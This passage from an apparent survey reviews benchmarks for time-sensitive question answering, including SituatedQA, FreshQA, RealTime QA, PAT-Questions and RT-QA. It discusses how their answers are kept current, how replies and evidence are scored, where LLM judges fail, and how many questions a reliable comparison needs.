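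A program then turned the timelines into triples of question, date and answer. Some triples use the date when an answer became correct, and others use random dates, at most two per answer, from the period while it stayed correct. For "How many seasons are there for American Horror Story?", the published triples give 9 on 13 September 2017 and 10 on 18 September 2019. Zhang and Choi add "as of" and the date to the question before giving it to a system. A system that answers 10 to the 2017 version gets no credit.

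For both answers, the worker probably counted the seasons that the network had ordered rather than those it had broadcast. The series' ninth season began on 18 September 2019, so 10 can't be the number broadcast by then, and in 2017, when the answer was 9, the seventh season was on air. A system that counted broadcast seasons would be marked wrong on both dates.

Such disagreements seem to be common. The checkers marked only 70% of the dated answers correct. Where a timeline covered 2018, its answer exactly matched the Natural Questions answer only about 40% of the time. Zhang and Choi examined 50 of the mismatches and attributed 12% to their own workers' mistakes. Most of the others came from ambiguous questions or from the same answer written in two ways, such as "Wilt Chamberlain" and "Chamberlain, Wilt".

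The workers earned 15 cents for each labelling task and 40 cents for writing or checking timelines. If each task covered one question, labelling all 8,972 questions three times cost about $4,000, and the timelines cost less than $3,000.

The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the gold answer. The last column also includes 400 evergreen questions with dates attached.

| System | Date the answer became correct | Date within the period | All test questions |
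|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval-based, question without its date | 14.2 | 16.0 | 19.4 |
| Retrieval-based, with the date | 18.5 | 15.9 | 18.6 |
| Retrieval-based, with the date and further training | 24.9 | 17.2 | 23.0 |
| Closed-book, question without its date | 12.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| Closed-book, with the date | 15.7 | 12.4 | 14.5 |
| Closed-book, with the date and further training | 18.3 | 16.2 | 18.3 |

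Zhang and Choi answered 100 of the questions and scored 57.0%, against 23.0% for the best system. Both scores are now mainly of historical interest, because the systems date from 2020 and 2021 and exact-match scoring penalised the people too, for instance when they wrote "5 July 1945" instead of "July 5, 1945".

The table shows that, after further training, both systems did better on the date an answer became correct than on a date in the middle of its period. TimeQA's easy and hard questions differ in the same way, probably because articles tend to state when something began. The best system also sometimes gave the answer for the wrong date. Its score rises from 23.0% to 29.7% if answers that were correct on any recorded date are counted.

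### Dated questions need dated documents

A system that searches the live web for the number of seasons of *American Horror Story* will mostly find the current number, whatever date the question gives. A fair test therefore needs documents from around the date in the question.

StreamingQA, which Liška and colleagues released in 2022, gives each question a date and takes its evidence from 14 years of dated news articles. A researcher can hide every article published after the question date, so that a system can't find a later answer. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of questions in StreamingQA at 146,000, some written by people and the rest by a language model. *PAT-Questions* (Meem, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) lists 410,000, but it gives the same figure for another dataset in the same table, so 146,000 is more likely to be right.

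*CRAG* (2024), a benchmark for retrieval-based systems, fixes some of its answers at the moment of a web search. Annotators wrote questions, ran a search for each, and recorded the answer that the results supported at that time. They also labelled how fast each answer changes, using four groups:

- real-time, where the answer changes over seconds, as Costco's stock price does;
- fast-changing, where it changes no more than daily;
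- slow-changing, where it changes no more than yearly;
- static, where it doesn't change.

A recorded stock price is correct only for the moment of the search. A researcher who runs the question a year later has to give the system the saved search results, because a live search would return a different price.

### New questions every week

Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022) issued new questions in *RealTime QA* instead of updating old answers. At 3 am GMT every Saturday, they posted about 30 multiple-choice questions taken from that week's news quizzes on the websites of CNN, *USA Today* and *The Week*. They immediately ran a Google search for each question and shared the articles it returned, which other teams could use or ignore. Teams could submit answers until the next set appeared a week later.

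One question from 8 July 2022 asked which head of state had announced his resignation that week. The gold answer was Boris Johnson, though he was a head of government. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, answered Shinzo Abe when given no documents. When given Google search results, it answered Andrew Cuomo, because Google had returned 2021 articles about his resignation as governor of New York.

On the 1,470 questions from the first year, GPT-3 chose the right answer 66.5% of the time when given Google search results. It scored 43.9% with passages from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia and 44.9% with no documents, so the four-year-old passages did not help. Kasai and colleagues answered 300 of the questions themselves using Google and got 96.7% right.

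These averages need a year's worth of questions to be reliable. At an accuracy of 66.5%, one week's 30 questions give a standard error of almost 9 points, which is too large to distinguish two systems unless one is far better. With 1,470 questions, the standard error is about 1.2 points.

Kasai and colleagues estimate that 10% to 12% of the news quiz questions don't require recent information. One example mentions Microsoft's retirement of Internet Explorer and then asks when the browser first appeared.

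Kasai and colleagues found that accuracy depended on when the search was run, even within a week of the questions' release. For the first six weeks of questions, accuracy held steady or rose for about 24 hours after release, as search engines caught up with the news, and then fell substantially. The researchers therefore allow late entries only if the system uses nothing published after the original deadline.

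Filtering the search by date would help enforce that rule. Kasai and colleagues chose not to limit their own searches to recent articles, because some questions need older ones and the right range varies. Their objection does not apply to excluding articles published after the question date, since a system could still read older ones.

### The same questions with new answers

FreshQA, by Vu and colleagues, keeps the same 600 questions and updates their answers. Researchers and paid freelancers wrote the questions, which are divided equally among four categories. The answer almost never changes for never-changing questions, typically changes over several years for slow-changing ones, and typically changes within a year for fast-changing ones. False-premise questions assume something untrue, for example "In which round did Novak Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open?", when he wasn't allowed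 to play.

Questions can move between categories. "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise in 2023, but it would become fast-changing if he married again. Each question has a next review date, so the maintainers don't have to recheck all 600 every time. Vu and colleagues also left out questions whose answers would probably change more than once a week.

They tested every system on 26 April 2023. The table gives the percentage correct by the stricter of their two marking standards.

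| System | Fast-changing | Slow-changing | Never-changing | False premise | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 12.0 | 4.0 | 64.3 | 33.9 | 28.6 |
| Google Search alone | 32.0 | 46.4 | 68.3 | 11.3 | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 with search results in the prompt | 59.2 | 77.6 | 94.4 | 71.0 | 75.6 |

A model can answer a mutable question correctly even if its knowledge is out of date. In April 2023, the most recent winner of the Emmy for best drama series was *Succession*, which had also won in 2020. A model trained in 2021 could give the right answer without knowing about the latest award.

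#### Answers from a database query

PAT-Questions, by Meem and colleagues, has 6,172 questions whose answers a program can update. About half ask for the current answer, such as which team Cristiano Ronaldo plays for, and the rest ask for the previous one. More than half take two steps, such as finding Ronaldo's current team and then naming its head coach.

Each question comes with a Wikidata query. For Ronaldo's team, the query sorts the teams listed for him by date and returns the latest. When he moves, an editor adds the new team, and the same query returns it. Most queries for two-step questions, such as who coaches Ronaldo's team, start from the intermediate answer, here the team, so the maintainers presumably have to refresh the one-step answers first. Otherwise the query would return the coach of his old club.

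The updated answers can be wrong or out of date if Wikidata is. Meem and colleagues checked 1,000 questions by hand when they built the set, and they warn that Wikidata can lag behind events. TimeQA was also built from Wikidata, and its crowdworkers found errors in some entries. Automatic updates aren't checked by people, so an error can stay in the gold answers until somebody notices it.

The models Meem and colleagues tested in 2023 and early 2024 did badly. GPT-3.5 got 11.7% of the one-step questions right without documents and 15.5% with search results. Part of the reason was that the answer appeared in the top five search results for only 19% of the one-step questions. A web version of GPT-4 got 6 of 50 two-step questions right, and its response to 38 was that it couldn't find the information.

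#### Answers from a program that reads websites

*Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents RT-QA, a set of 320 Chinese questions about subjects such as weather, finance, sport and transport. The questions cover facts that Wikidata doesn't hold, such as tomorrow's concert listings or the last three days' temperatures. Each question comes with a short program that fetches the answer from a website when the test is run.

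One question is "Are there any performances at the National Centre for the Performing Arts tomorrow?" Its program works out tomorrow's date, then searches the centre's website for events on that date and prints them. Zhou and colleagues publish the program's output from 31 October and 1 November 2025. Both outputs give "tomorrow" as 1 November, but one lists three performances and the other finds none. At least one output must be wrong or misprinted, although people had reviewed every program.

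Writing such a program by hand takes about four hours. Zhou and colleagues had an AI agent, running on Anthropic's Claude 4.5, write the programs and check them against screenshots of the websites. The agent produced a program in 71% of attempts, and 96.3% of those programs passed a human check. They estimate that this cuts human work to about three minutes per question, which would be 16 hours for the whole set instead of 1,280.

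Websites change, and about 5% of the programs needed repair during the evaluation. Another agent fixed all of them. But repair starts only when a program crashes, returns nothing or gives an obviously invalid answer. If a redesigned page led a program to return a plausible but wrong temperature, every model that gave the correct temperature would be marked wrong.

Zhou and colleagues tested eight models every day from 10 to 15 January 2026. The models could search the web and open pages, and the programs fetched the gold answers at the same time.

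| Model | Six-day average | Lowest day | Highest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 46.5 | 43.2 | 49.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 45.2 | 43.1 | 48.4 |
| Claude 4.5 | 43.0 | 40.7 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 45.9 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.4 | 37.6 | 41.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.3 | 34.8 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 35.1 | 30.1 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.7 | 24.5 | 35.6 |

Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026. They do suggest that finding a fact on a live website is harder than finding it in the news. With search, GPT-5.2 scored at least 74% on Zhang, McKeown and Muresan's questions about recent news. A news article usually states the fact outright, whereas an RT-QA question may require reading a whole list or averaging figures from several days. The two tests also differed in language, search tools and marking, so the size of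 the gap is uncertain.

About a fifth of the errors in RT-QA involved time. One question described a city as the place where a certain institute had opened on 28 October 2025, and asked which exhibitions were starting at the city's museum "this month". The model identified the city as Shenzhen but looked for exhibitions in October 2025, although the instructions gave the current date, which was in January 2026.

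Zhou and colleagues call this temporal confusion. They argue that it explains why scores were often lower on questions needing one extra step than on questions needing two or more. To test this, they added a warning to the instructions and reran the questions on 20 January. The score on questions needing one extra step was 40.4%, which they compare with 37.3% on questions needing two or more.

There is little evidence that the warning had an effect. The one-step group had already scored 40.2% on 15 January without it, so the warning may have done nothing. The order of the two groups changed because the harder group fell 7 points from 44.1%, which could easily be chance with only 59 questions in that group. There is better evidence that instructions matter overall. Qwen3-235B's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 30.6% as Zhou and colleagues added guidance about dates and the current time.

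### Who keeps the answers current

The table compares the upkeep of these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What changes | Who changes it, and how often | Work involved | Latest dated sign of upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SituatedQA | Nothing | Nobody | None after 2021 | Answers go up to February 2021 |
| RealTime QA | The questions | Its authors, weekly | Running a script and checking about 30 questions | Results up to June 2023 |
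| FreshQA | The answers | Its authors, "weekly or upon request" | $2 to write each question, then checking by hand | Version of 28 October 2024 |
| PAT-Questions | The answers | A scheduled program, quarterly | Almost none | Answers for December 2023 |
| RT-QA | The answers | A program, at every test | Three minutes of human time and about 160,000 tokens to set up each question, then repairs | Tests in January 2026 |

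FreshQA's entry is based on the FreshLLMs project page, where the version dated 28 October 2024 has its next update scheduled for a week later. Updates may have continued since then, but researchers who use FreshQA in late 2026 should check when its answers were last revised.

It is also unclear how long RealTime QA kept adding questions. Kasai and colleagues had collected 4,356 by June 2023, and Stanford AIMS Lab's catalogue entry, *RealTime QA*, lists 7,877 items. The weekly sets could have continued for another two years, or the entry could count some questions twice, since it covers both multiple-choice and free-text answers. It doesn't give the date of the newest question.

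PAT-Questions depends least on its authors to keep its answers current. Meem and colleagues promised quarterly updates, and most of the facts they chose change at most once every six months. If the updates have stopped, anyone can refresh the answers by rerunning the queries, as long as Wikidata still stores the facts in the same way. For FreshQA, a person has to look up each answer.

### How many of the questions are mutable

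People often use these benchmarks to test current knowledge, but about half of their questions may be evergreen. Lauriola had a language model label samples from three of the benchmarks by how often the answer changes.

| Answer changes | FreshQA | RealTime QA | SituatedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never, in the period considered | 51.0% | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Occasionally | 36.8% | 8.9% | 34.4% |
| Often | 10.5% | 36.6% | 8.9% |
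| Almost continuously | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

FreshQA's 51.0% follows from its design, because a quarter of its questions have answers that never change and another quarter have false premises, most of which will stay false.

SituatedQA's 56.3% reflects Zhang and Choi's decision to add about 6,700 triples made from evergreen questions to about 6,000 made from mutable ones, so that the data would also include dates that don't affect the answer. Triples from evergreen questions are therefore about 53% of the whole set, but only 14% of the test set (400 of 2,795), so test scores mostly measure performance on mutable questions.

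The figure for RealTime QA is less believable. Lauriola's model received each question's date, so it probably treated "this week" as one fixed week. Even if we accept that reading, an average over RealTime QA isn't like one over evergreen questions, because a system still has to find news that is only days old.

Answers that change by the minute are scarce in all three sets. Some of FreshQA's 1.3% are probably mislabelled, because Vu and colleagues tried to exclude any answer likely to change more than once a week. Lauriola also reports sampling 1,000 questions from each dataset, although FreshQA has only 600. Stock prices and live scores are hard to include when people update the answers by hand, because the gold answer would be out of date before anyone could use it. RT-QA can include them because its programs fetch the answer during the test.

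### Asking how long an answer will last

RecencyQA, which Piryani and colleagues published in March 2026, needs much less upkeep because a system only has to choose, from twelve options, how soon the answer to a question is likely to change, rather than give the answer itself. A system that can judge this well could use it to decide when to search.

Piryani and colleagues took questions from FreshQA, PAT-Questions and SituatedQA, and had a language model write about 2,400 more from descriptions of real events. After they removed duplicates and questions with inconsistent labels, 4,031 questions remained. For 1,121 of these, the right option depends on circumstances, such as whether the Olympic Games are under way.

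Of the six open models tested, Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters did best, choosing the labelled option for 52.1% of the questions after seeing a few examples. When neighbouring options also counted as correct, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters had the highest score, 81.1%.

People scored 76% for choosing the exact option and 81% when neighbouring options also counted. The models were therefore about as good as people at judging roughly how long an answer lasts, but worse at choosing the exact option. The comparison is loose because the people labelled only a sample and, unlike the models, saw a short description of the circumstances. The labels also came from Meta's Llama 3.3, so a model may score higher by making the same mistakes as Llama.

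Piryani and colleagues then gave Gemma the same question with two descriptions that called for different options. It chose correctly for one description 46.7% of the time and for the other 45.1%, but for both only 14.8% of the time. Independent successes would have given about 21% (0.467 × 0.451). Gemma probably often chose the same option whatever the description, which is a problem for a system that has to search more often during the Olympics than before them.

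### Comparing scores from different dates

RT-QA gives the clearest evidence of how much scores can change when a benchmark's answers are renewed. On 10 January 2026, Claude 4.5 scored 42.9% and GPT-5.2 scored 38.2%. Five days later, GPT-5.2 scored 45.9% and Claude 4.5 scored 40.9%. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 30.1% to 41.6% overnight.

Some of the day-to-day variation in a model's score is chance. At 35% accuracy on 320 questions, the standard error is about 2.7 points, so two scores for the same model can differ by several points through chance alone. An 11-point jump is harder to explain that way. Zhou and colleagues attribute the swings mainly to models relying on the short extracts in search results, so that a score depends on whether the search engine shows the answer that day. Researchers who compare models on such a benchmark should test them all on the same several days.

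FreshQA scores are harder to compare across years. Vu and colleagues advise researchers to use the latest version of the dataset, which keeps the answers current but means that papers from different years use different gold answers. Without search, GPT-4 scored 28.6% in April 2023, and GPT-5.2 scored 72.2% in tests published in 2026. Some of that gain surely comes from the newer model's greater knowledge, but the size of the gain also depends on the marking and on how long before each test the model's training data ended. A model tested a month after its training cutoff has an advantage over an equally good one tested a year after.

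Updating a benchmark's answers can also change scores less than one would expect. Meem and colleagues recorded answers to PAT-Questions for December 2021 and December 2023, and gave GPT-3.5 search results from January 2024. On the one-step questions, it scored 15.5% against the 2023 answers and 14.8% against the 2021 answers. Many answers hadn't changed in two years, and the model got most of the rest wrong. A reader who saw only one of those scores couldn't tell whether the system was up to date. Scoring the questions whose answers had changed separately, as Zhang and Choi did with their stable and updated groups, would show this much more clearly.

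Dated answers let researchers compare old and new systems, as long as both use the same evidence. Limiting a web search to pages published before the question date helps only partly, because a page can keep its original date after an edit. Saving the documents at the time of the first test is safer. Researchers can then give the same documents to a model released years later, though this tests how well the model reads them but not whether it could have found them.

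## How answers to time-sensitive questions are scored

Even when gold answers are current, a reply can be hard to mark, because a system can give the right name with the wrong date or take the right name from an old article. For example, FreshQA includes a question about the most recent winner of the Emmy for best drama series. When Vu and colleagues tested their models on 26 April 2023, the answer was *Succession*, which had won in September 2022. It had also won in 2020, before *The Crown* won in 2021, so a system could have taken the right name from a 2020 article.

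Suppose someone put this question to four systems that day, and each cited one article with its reply.

| Reply | What the system wrote | Article it cited |
|---|---|---|
| Current | *Succession*, in September 2022 | Report on the 2022 ceremony |
| Outdated | *The Crown*, in September 2021 | Report on the 2021 ceremony |
| Misdated | *Succession*, in September 2021 | Report on the 2022 ceremony |
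| Poorly sourced | *Succession* | Report on the 2020 ceremony |

The next table shows how these replies score under the rules described below. Exact match is applied only to the title in each reply, because the full wording of even the current reply would not match the gold answer.

| Rule | Current | Outdated | Misdated | Poorly sourced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, gold answer from April 2023 | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
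| Exact match, gold answer from April 2022 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| FreshQA, Relaxed | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| FreshQA, Strict | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| TDBench, answer | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| TDBench, time | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| TDBench, answer and time | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| TEMPO, coverage of the 2022 ceremony | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

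Even with an up-to-date gold answer, exact match gives the same mark to three replies of very different quality.

Exact match also gives "The Crown", an outdated answer, the same zero as a series that never won. The difference matters to developers because an outdated answer calls for newer information, unlike an invented one. *PACMI*, a 2026 paper on AI agents that keep long-term memories, has a language model mark the two faults separately, and counts an old memory as a fault only if the answer relies on it as if it were current. Saying that *Succession* took the award back from *The Crown* would therefore not count as a fault.

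### Relaxed and strict marking

Vu and colleagues marked replies to FreshQA by hand under two standards. Under the relaxed standard, the main answer must be correct, but the reply can include invented or outdated details that don't much affect that answer. Under the strict standard, every claim in the reply must be true and up to date. Under both, the reply must give a definite answer and point out any false premise in the question.

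One published example is a reply that correctly names Novak Djokovic as the winner of the biggest single-tournament payday in tennis but wrongly adds that he won it at the 2021 Australian Open. The reply passes under Relaxed scoring but fails under Strict scoring.

If a model hedges a correct answer by citing its knowledge cutoff, the answer fails Strict only when it could have changed since then. One model said that the United Nations had 193 members as of its knowledge cutoff in September 2021. The number was still right, but the reply fails Strict because a reader can't tell whether it still holds. A model that put the same hedge before naming Ali Daei as the first footballer to score 100 international goals passes both standards, because later goals can't change who was first.

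The choice of standard can change which method scores higher. Vu and colleagues tried two ways of prompting Google's PaLM on questions about facts from before 2022. Under Relaxed, asking it to reason step by step raised its accuracy by 29.7 points, and showing it a few worked examples raised it by 21.9. Under Strict, step-by-step reasoning raised it by 26.9 points and the examples by 36.1. Step-by-step replies are longer and leave more room for invented details.

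Vu and colleagues treat the difference between a model's two scores as a measure of hallucination, or invented content. The measure is rough because some of PaLM's drop under Strict came from stray formatting marks in its output, and some of GPT-4's came from hedged answers like the one about the United Nations.

### Marking the dates

TDBench, which generates questions from dated database tables, has three scores:

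- answer accuracy is the share of replies with the correct answer;
- time accuracy is the share with the correct dates, with half a mark when a question needs two dates and the model gets one;
- answer-time accuracy is the share with the correct answer and every date correct, with no half marks.

Which dates are scored depends on the question. Only the end date matters when a question asks which president's term ended before a certain day, but both the start and end dates matter when it asks whose term contained a given period. The instructions tell the model to state the dates it used, so the poorly sourced Emmy reply fails the time score only because it gives none. If the system had added "September 2022" from memory, the reply would have passed every TDBench score.

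Kim and colleagues tested eight models on questions about current facts. These are the percentages for four of them, and the average for all eight, on questions drawn from Wikipedia:

| Model | Answer correct | Answer and date correct | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.9 | 48.8 | 25.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.3 | 32.8 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.6 | 56.7 | 7.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 42.9 | 30.9 | 12.0 |
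| Average of eight | 56.9 | 35.2 | 21.7 |

On average, nearly two in five correct answers (21.7 of 56.9) came with a wrong date. GPT-4o led on answers alone, but Llama led when the dates also had to be right. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are better evidence about the measure than about current systems.

Whether to mark an answer wrong for an incorrect date depends on how the answer will be used. Kim and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly names Sweden's monarch but gives the wrong year for his accession. The error doesn't matter to someone who only wanted the name, but in a legal or medical record, a wrong start date can be as harmful as a wrong name.

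Time accuracy means little by itself, because a model can evidently find the right dates and still choose the wrong name. On questions with one answer, Mixtral's time accuracy was 78.1% but its answer accuracy was only 49.9% when its prompt included the relevant database rows.

### Marking the evidence

These rules score a reply without checking what it is based on. *TEMPO* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, January 2026) scores the documents that a search step retrieves. Its 1,730 questions come from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and many require comparing two periods, for example to describe how Bitcoin's block reorganisations have changed since 2017. GPT-4o, a language model, reads each retrieved document and decides whether it helps with the part of the question that concerns time.

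Let k be the number of documents retrieved. The simplest score, Temporal Relevance, is the share of the k documents that help. Temporal Precision also rewards a system for putting those documents near the top:

Temporal Precision = average, over the helpful documents, of (helpful documents at or above this position / this position)

If a system retrieves five documents and only those in positions 1 and 4 help, its Temporal Relevance is 2/5, or 40%. Its Temporal Precision is the average of 1/1 and 2/4, or 75%. Temporal Precision can overstate retrieval quality, since one helpful document followed by nine useless ones scores 100%.

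Temporal Coverage is the score closest to the question of whether evidence fits the period:

Temporal Coverage = required periods that at least one document covers / required periods

If both helpful documents in the example are about 2017 and the question also needs recent evidence, coverage is 1/2. The Emmy question needs evidence about only one period, the 2022 ceremony. The 2020 article doesn't cover it, so the poorly sourced reply scores zero. Temporal Relevance would be less reliable here because its instructions don't give GPT-4o the date of the question, so GPT-4o might well accept a 2020 article as recent.

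Abdallah and colleagues tested twelve retrieval systems, then had Llama 3 answer the questions using documents from three of those systems. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100. The retrieval scores below are percentages for the top ten documents.

| Source of documents | Temporal Relevance | Temporal Precision | Temporal Coverage | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, a keyword search | 11.1 | 24.0 | 32.8 | 73.8 |
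| BGE | 34.0 | 53.7 | 66.1 | 74.8 |
| DiVeR | 41.3 | 62.0 | 71.4 | 75.6 |
| No documents | – | – | – | 77.3 |
| The right documents | – | – | – | 80.5 |

The three systems' answer scores are within two points of each other, although DiVeR covered more than twice as many of the required periods as BM25. All three scored lower than the model did without search. Abdallah and colleagues suspect that documents from the wrong period mislead the model, but they didn't test this, and any distracting document might have the same effect.

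The best systems reportedly fail to provide complete evidence for about 30% of the questions that compare periods. That is the lowest figure consistent with DiVeR's coverage of 71.4%, and it would require every incomplete search to miss both periods. If every incomplete search found one of the two periods, 57% of searches would be incomplete.

Checking that a passage contains the answer's words doesn't establish that it supports the answer. For *MRAG*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2024) had people mark which Wikipedia passages support the answers to questions that specify a time. On questions adapted from SituatedQA, the top-ranked passage contained the answer's words 85.8% of the time but was one of the marked passages only 45.0% of the time. This gap somewhat overstates the problem, because annotators marked at most two passages per question and others may support the answer equally well.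 When the researchers reworded the dates in the questions without changing the answers, the two figures fell to 54.7% and 20.3%.

### Outdated assumptions that a reply never states

Some replies depend on a fact that neither the user nor the system mentions. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tests for this using recent deaths and departures from office. For example, Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist, died on 5 March 2026. The direct question is whether he is alive, and the indirect one asks for veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword to a book on programming languages. A reply that recommends Hoare is wrong because it assumes he is alive, even if it never says so.

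An indirect question has many good answers, so it can't be scored against a single gold answer. Phukan and colleagues mark a reply correct if it doesn't recommend the person who has died. They keep a question only if the model recommended that person in all three tries with search turned off, which makes it less likely that the model later leaves the person out by chance. This can still happen, because search results can bring up other names even if the model doesn't detect the death.

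The table gives accuracy on the questions about deaths, with each developer's own search tool and the model set to reason at length.

| Model | Direct question | Indirect question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 92.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 87.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5 | 69.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.5 | 64.5 |

The models could nearly always find the change when asked about it. Phukan and colleagues gave all the models the same search tool, read their search records, and found that most failures involving deaths happened because the models never checked. Benchmarks like FreshQA ask about the changing fact directly, so they correspond to the direct column.

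### When a language model does the marking

To save marking by hand, Vu and colleagues also built FreshEval, which uses a language model to judge replies. Its judgments matched those of human markers on about 96% of 100 replies under both the Relaxed and Strict standards. Two human markers agreed with each other on 99% under Relaxed and 96% under Strict.

Agreement on ordinary replies is weak evidence that a judge model will grade correctly when its knowledge is out of date. A model trained before a fact changed may have learned the old answer, and it may grade by that answer instead of the gold answer it was told to follow.

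Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, created such conflicts on purpose. They replaced gold answers with wrong ones, either unrelated names or plausible alternatives, and wrote replies that matched the old or the new gold answer. A judge that follows instructions should mark a reply by the gold answer it has, whatever it believes. These are the percentages of correct verdicts on FreshQA questions:

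| Judge | Before an unrelated swap | After | Before a plausible swap | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.1 | 64.3 | 98.0 | 89.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.1 | 69.7 | 98.9 | 97.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning first | 97.7 | 93.9 | 98.8 | 98.9 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.1 | 100.0 | 99.7 |

When the correct answer to a question changes in real life, the change resembles the plausible swap, because the new answer is usually of the same type as the old one, as when one chief executive replaces another. GPT-4o made mistakes on 10.4% of its verdicts under that swap. Across the study, the worst failures were rejections of replies that matched the new gold answer, which in a real test would be the up-to-date replies. These made up half of all cases, so if all of GPT-4o's mistakes were of this kind, it rejected about a fifth of them. GPT-5 made almost none of these mistakes.

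The effect was weaker on fast-changing facts, probably because judges haven't learned a firm answer to them. The greater risk is probably with facts that stayed the same for decades and then changed. For example, a judge trained before September 2022 would have learned that Elizabeth II was the British monarch. Better instructions only partly helped GPT-4o. A firmer instruction to follow the gold answer cut its loss on plausible swaps from 8.4 points to 7.4, and asking it to reason first cut the loss to 2.1.

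Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found a model's marking unreliable for the same reason and switched to multiple-choice questions, which need no judge. Their results also suggest that newer models may have the same problem. GPT-5.2, told to answer only from a passage, scored about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted its knowledge in an implausible way than when it agreed. The drop may be smaller for changes in the news, which are seldom as implausible as the paper's example, that a dance party made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars.

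Judges have a different weakness when they check whether a cited document is current. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, used 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced. They gave each judge an answer citing the old standard, along with both documents' titles, dates and summaries. In some runs they added a record of replacements with half its entries deleted, so that it wrongly listed 24 of the replaced standards as still in force. The table shows how many of the outdated citations each judge caught for those 24 standards.

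| Judge | Documents alone | With the incomplete record | With the record and a warning that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The judges relied on the record more than on the dates in front of them. With a complete record they caught at least 47 of the 48 cases, but so would a simple program that looks up each citation. A judge improves on that program only where the record has gaps, and warning the judge about the gaps helps. The warning also brought back false alarms, in which a judge flagged an older standard that a newer one had amended but not replaced.

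Shah and colleagues also asked about dates before each replacement, when citing the old standard was correct. With no record, three of the judges accepted all 48 of these answers and Claude objected to three. Pairs of questions that differ only in their date are a good test, since a judge that rejects every old document would get one question in each pair wrong. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to run such tests. Judges scored 0.945 for keeping a verdict when an edit didn't affect correctness, but only 0.319 for changing it when a small edit did. Changing 2022 to 2021 in the Emmy reply is an edit of the second kind.

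Scoring is safest when the judge needs no knowledge of its own. In *BlindToChange*, the judge only had to decide whether a reply recommended a named person or stated a known change, and it agreed with a human on 98.5% to 100% of the replies checked.

### What to report with a score

Anyone reading a score on questions whose answers change over time needs to know the question date, the date of the run, the date of any document snapshot, and whether the researchers told the model the current date.

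The correct answer to "Which show most recently won the Emmy for Outstanding Drama Series, and when?" depends on when the question is asked. "*Succession*, in September 2022" would have been fully correct in April 2023, but a year later the date would have been wrong because *Succession* won again in January 2024. A system that read only a Wikipedia snapshot from December 2021 would answer *The Crown*, which is faithful to its documents. A scorer would need the snapshot's date to distinguish that answer from a reading error.

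A system that is told the current date can have an advantage over one that isn't. In tests by Vu and colleagues, only ChatGPT and GPT-4 had access to the current date. Phukan and colleagues avoided this problem in their runs with a common search tool by telling each model the test date and its own knowledge cutoff.

Benchmarks should also report results by category, because an average can hide large differences. With the common search tool and little reasoning, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 35.5% of the indirect questions about deaths and 83.5% of those about people leaving office, for an average of 59.5%.

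### How many questions, and in what mix

The standard error formula for an accuracy *a* can be turned round to give the number of questions *n* needed for a chosen standard error *s*:

n = a × (1 − a) / s²

At 50% accuracy, a standard error of 2.5 points requires 400 questions (0.25 / 0.000625). A standard error of 5 points requires 100, and 1 point requires 2,500. Accuracy of 50% is the worst case; at 80%, a standard error of 2.5 points requires 256 questions. FreshQA's test set has 125 questions in each of its four categories, which gives a standard error of about 4.5 points per category at 50% accuracy.

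These numbers apply to each category a researcher wants to report, and they are hard to reach with ordinary questions. About 16.5% of NQ-Open questions are mutable, so finding 400 requires searching about 2,400 questions. By Lauriola's labels, only 1.3% of MS MARCO queries have answers that change almost continuously, so finding 400 of those would require searching about 31,000.

Comparing two systems takes more questions than measuring one. If each answers its own sample of 400, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points, so a gap of less than 7 points could easily be chance. It is better to give both systems the same questions and count only those that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Small samples are still risky, because, as Shah and colleagues point out, the result can't pass the usual 5% test for chance with fewer than six such questions, even if they all favor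 the same system.

A test can copy the mix of questions that people ask, or include equal numbers from each category and reweight the results. Suppose a researcher can ask 800 questions, one in five questions that people ask is mutable, and a system correctly answers 65% of the mutable questions and 80% of the rest.

| | Copies real use | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Mutable questions | 160 | 400 |
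| Evergreen questions | 640 | 400 |
| Standard error, mutable | 3.8 points | 2.4 points |
| Standard error, evergreen | 1.6 points | 2.0 points |
| Plain average | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| Average weighted by real use | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| Standard error of the weighted average | 1.5 points | 1.7 points |

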